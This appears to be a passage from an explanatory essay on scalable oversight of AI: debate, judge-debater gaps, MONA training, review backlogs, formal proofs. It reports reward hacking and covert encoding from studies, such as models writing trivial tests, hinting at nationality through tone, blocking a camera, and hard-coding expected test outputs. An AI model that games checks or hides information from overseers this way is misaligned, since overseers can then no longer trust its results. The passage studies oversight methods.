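In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AIs work through their disagreement step by step instead of debating, then present the judge with a consensus. Compared with debate, this improved the weakest judges' results by 6.3 per cent on average, but stronger judges did slightly worse. Weak judges apparently find an agreed answer easier to check than a dispute between skilled opponents. But a board that relies on consensus loses the agent with a reason to expose the plan's faults, which could be dangerous if both AIs overlook the same fault.

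Irving and colleagues worried that people might believe whatever they wanted to hear. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that debate helped human judges overcome their prior beliefs. When several judges took a weighted vote, their accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Weaker language models got no comparable benefit in most settings, and debate sometimes made them less accurate. Adding more of these models as judges didn't help significantly either.

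The difference between people and models matters because human time is expensive. Irving and colleagues expected developers to train models to predict people's verdicts and use those predictions in most debates. A model trained this way might judge better than those in the recent experiments, but developers would have to test it on cases where the persuasive answer is wrong.

### A wider gap between judge and debater

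Judges in these experiments were usually only somewhat weaker than the debaters. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated what happens as the gap grows. They measured this gap with Elo ratings, a chess system in which a player rated 400 points higher should win about ten games out of eleven. For general ability, they used ratings based on people's votes between chatbots' answers, and they calculated separate ratings for each model as a debater and as a judge.

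On questions about common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges, but they were no better at getting a judge to choose the wrong answer. Engels and colleagues find this promising because it suggests that a good judge might cope with much more persuasive debaters. But it also means that stronger debaters did little to help a weak judge. At a gap of 400 points, they estimate that oversight by debate succeeds 51.7 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a judge who guessed.

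That estimate assumes the best number of intermediate steps, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. It comes from lines fitted to results from separate debates, and Engels and colleagues did not test a whole chain. They also found that, on one other set of questions, performance in either role did not improve much with ability. The exact figure is therefore uncertain, but it gives little reason to expect debate alone to work across a very large gap in ability.

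### Rewarding a step before its results are known

Short-horizon training, which came up earlier as a way to weaken a planner, also bears on plans that a checker can't follow. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call their version myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA). Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a step credit for later rewards too, but MONA gives it credit only for

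rᴵ + rᴬ,

where rᴵ is the step's immediate reward and rᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing the step's results. The AI can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote a program to pass them. The scorer checked whether the tests were correct but not whether they were thorough. As an invented example, suppose thorough and trivial tests both earn 0.9, and the program then earns 0.6 against thorough tests and 1.0 against trivial ones. Ordinary training adds the two scores, giving 1.5 for thorough tests and 1.9 for trivial ones, so it favours trivial tests. MONA scores the test-writing step separately, and both kinds of tests earn 0.9 there, so it does not favour trivial tests.

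The real results followed this pattern. Models with ordinary training learned to write trivial tests and earned more of the measured reward than models trained with MONA, but the MONA models' programs did better on thorough held-out tests. The scorer gave both groups the same feedback and did not need to detect the trick.

MONA also prevented the unwanted strategy in two other experiments:

- **Loans.** A model summarised a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then used the summary to accept or reject it. The researchers had arranged the data so that nationality predicted the right answer. With ordinary training, the model conveyed nationality through the summary's tone, describing the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one. With MONA, nationality did not affect its decisions.
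- **Boxes.** An agent in a small grid world had to push one box into a hole, and a camera ended the task when it saw a box go in. An agent that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box and then scored with both. The MONA agent pushed in a single box as intended.

The method requires the overseer to judge a plan from the plan itself, without trying it out. In the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues also tried basing approval on what happened when a fixed copy of the model used the summary to make a decision. The model learned to influence the copy through the summary's tone, and nationality affected decisions again. Since approval can't depend on such trials, any mistake in the overseer's opinion stays uncorrected during training.

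MONA also can't prevent cheating that takes only one step. In the programming task, a model could still write code that recognised each test and printed the expected answer. A surgery planner could also cheat in one step, by starting the waiting-time clock later. MONA would discourage this only if the overseer understood the change and marked it down by more than the immediate reward. The agent still has a reason to make each step look better to the overseer than it is.

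The drawback of MONA is that it rules out good plans that people don't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move that AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, played in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. Experts first thought the move was a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant. A system trained with MONA would probably never learn such a move, because an overseer would have marked it down. Farquhar and colleagues think this drawback outweighs the method's benefits for today's systems, and propose it for much more capable ones.

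### Reviewing real work

People who check AI's work on the job also have to keep up with how much it produces. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a study of a company with a "2x" mandate, describes this problem in its title. Suppose a team can review 100 software changes a week, and AI raises the number submitted from 100 to 200. After ten weeks, 1,000 changes are waiting for review. The team can avoid this backlog by spending half as long on each change, but then it works under the kind of time pressure that Wen and colleagues' evaluators faced.

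Research is slower to check than most code. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars of computing. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions. A reviewer who checked only whether the code ran would have rated their work much higher.

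The papers' original authors graded the results. They had already studied the questions, so they were unusually well placed to judge the answers. The researchers avoided ordinary peer review because they consider it overstretched, inconsistent and often poor. Two papers can't show how well agents do research in general. But the method shows that a good check can require people who have already done the work, and a board judging a new kind of plan can't consult anyone who has carried it out.

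An automatic test suite can check thousands of programs in the time a person needs to read one, but it covers only the cases its author chose. It can also reject correct programs, for instance when they print the right answer in an unexpected format.

Formal proof is the strictest automatic check. Someone writes a claim and its proof in a language a computer can process, and the computer checks that every step follows from the ones before. Nobody has to trust the proof's author or understand how the author found it, so even a much more capable AI could supply the proof. If the checking software works, the only remaining questions are whether the assumptions are true and whether the theorem says what people meant.

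For example, a planner could prove that its timetable never puts two operations in the same theatre at once, and that the average recorded wait will be at most ten weeks if operations take as long as predicted. The plan to start the clock six weeks later satisfies the theorem about waits. To exclude that plan, the board would have to define waiting time from the original referral, and it would need further theorems for everything else it cares about. A proof therefore shows that the plan meets the stated criteria, but the board still has to state enough of them.

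### From answers to plans

Most of these experiments used questions with two possible answers, one of them right. To see what their results might mean for a board, suppose that its accuracy on plans matched a human or model judge's accuracy on questions, and was the same for harmful plans as for good ones:

| How the board checks | Accuracy in the experiments | Harmful share of approved plans, if 1% of submitted plans are harmful | If 90% are harmful |
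|---|---|---|---|
| With debate, at Engels and colleagues' 400-point gap | 51.7% | 0.93% | 89% |
| Alone, like Khan and colleagues' human judges | 60% | 0.67% | 86% |
| With debate, like the same judges | 88% | 0.14% | 55% |
| With debate, counting only confident verdicts | 94% | 0.06% | 36% |

Debate would help a board that receives mostly good plans. If a powerful search had filled the queue with harmful ones, more than half of the plans approved after a debate would still be harmful. The board could lower that share further by abstaining when unsure, which would usually be acceptable because keeping the present arrangements for another month is seldom a disaster.

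Even these figures may be too optimistic, because Khan and colleagues' debaters argued over a finished text. A debater could prove what a character had done by quoting the text. Khan and colleagues note that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a different story. A hospital's records would provide the same kind of evidence in a debate about referral dates, but not in one about patients' trust. Irving and colleagues similarly note that nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the result is never revealed.

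Also, neither Khan and colleagues nor Kenton and colleagues trained their AIs to win debates. Khan and colleagues had a model write several arguments and chose the most persuasive, which gave them better arguments without changing the model. Training debaters to convince a judge could make them more truthful, as Irving and colleagues hope, or better at exploiting the judge's weaknesses, as happened when Wen and colleagues trained models without an opponent. Kenton and colleagues call such training the most immediate next step.

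To measure a board's accuracy on real plans, we would need records of which approved plans turned out to be harmful. An untreated patient would appear in those records within months. An infection that spreads between hospitals might appear years later, after several other changes that could also have caused it. If nobody traces it back to the plan, the board's approval will be recorded as correct.
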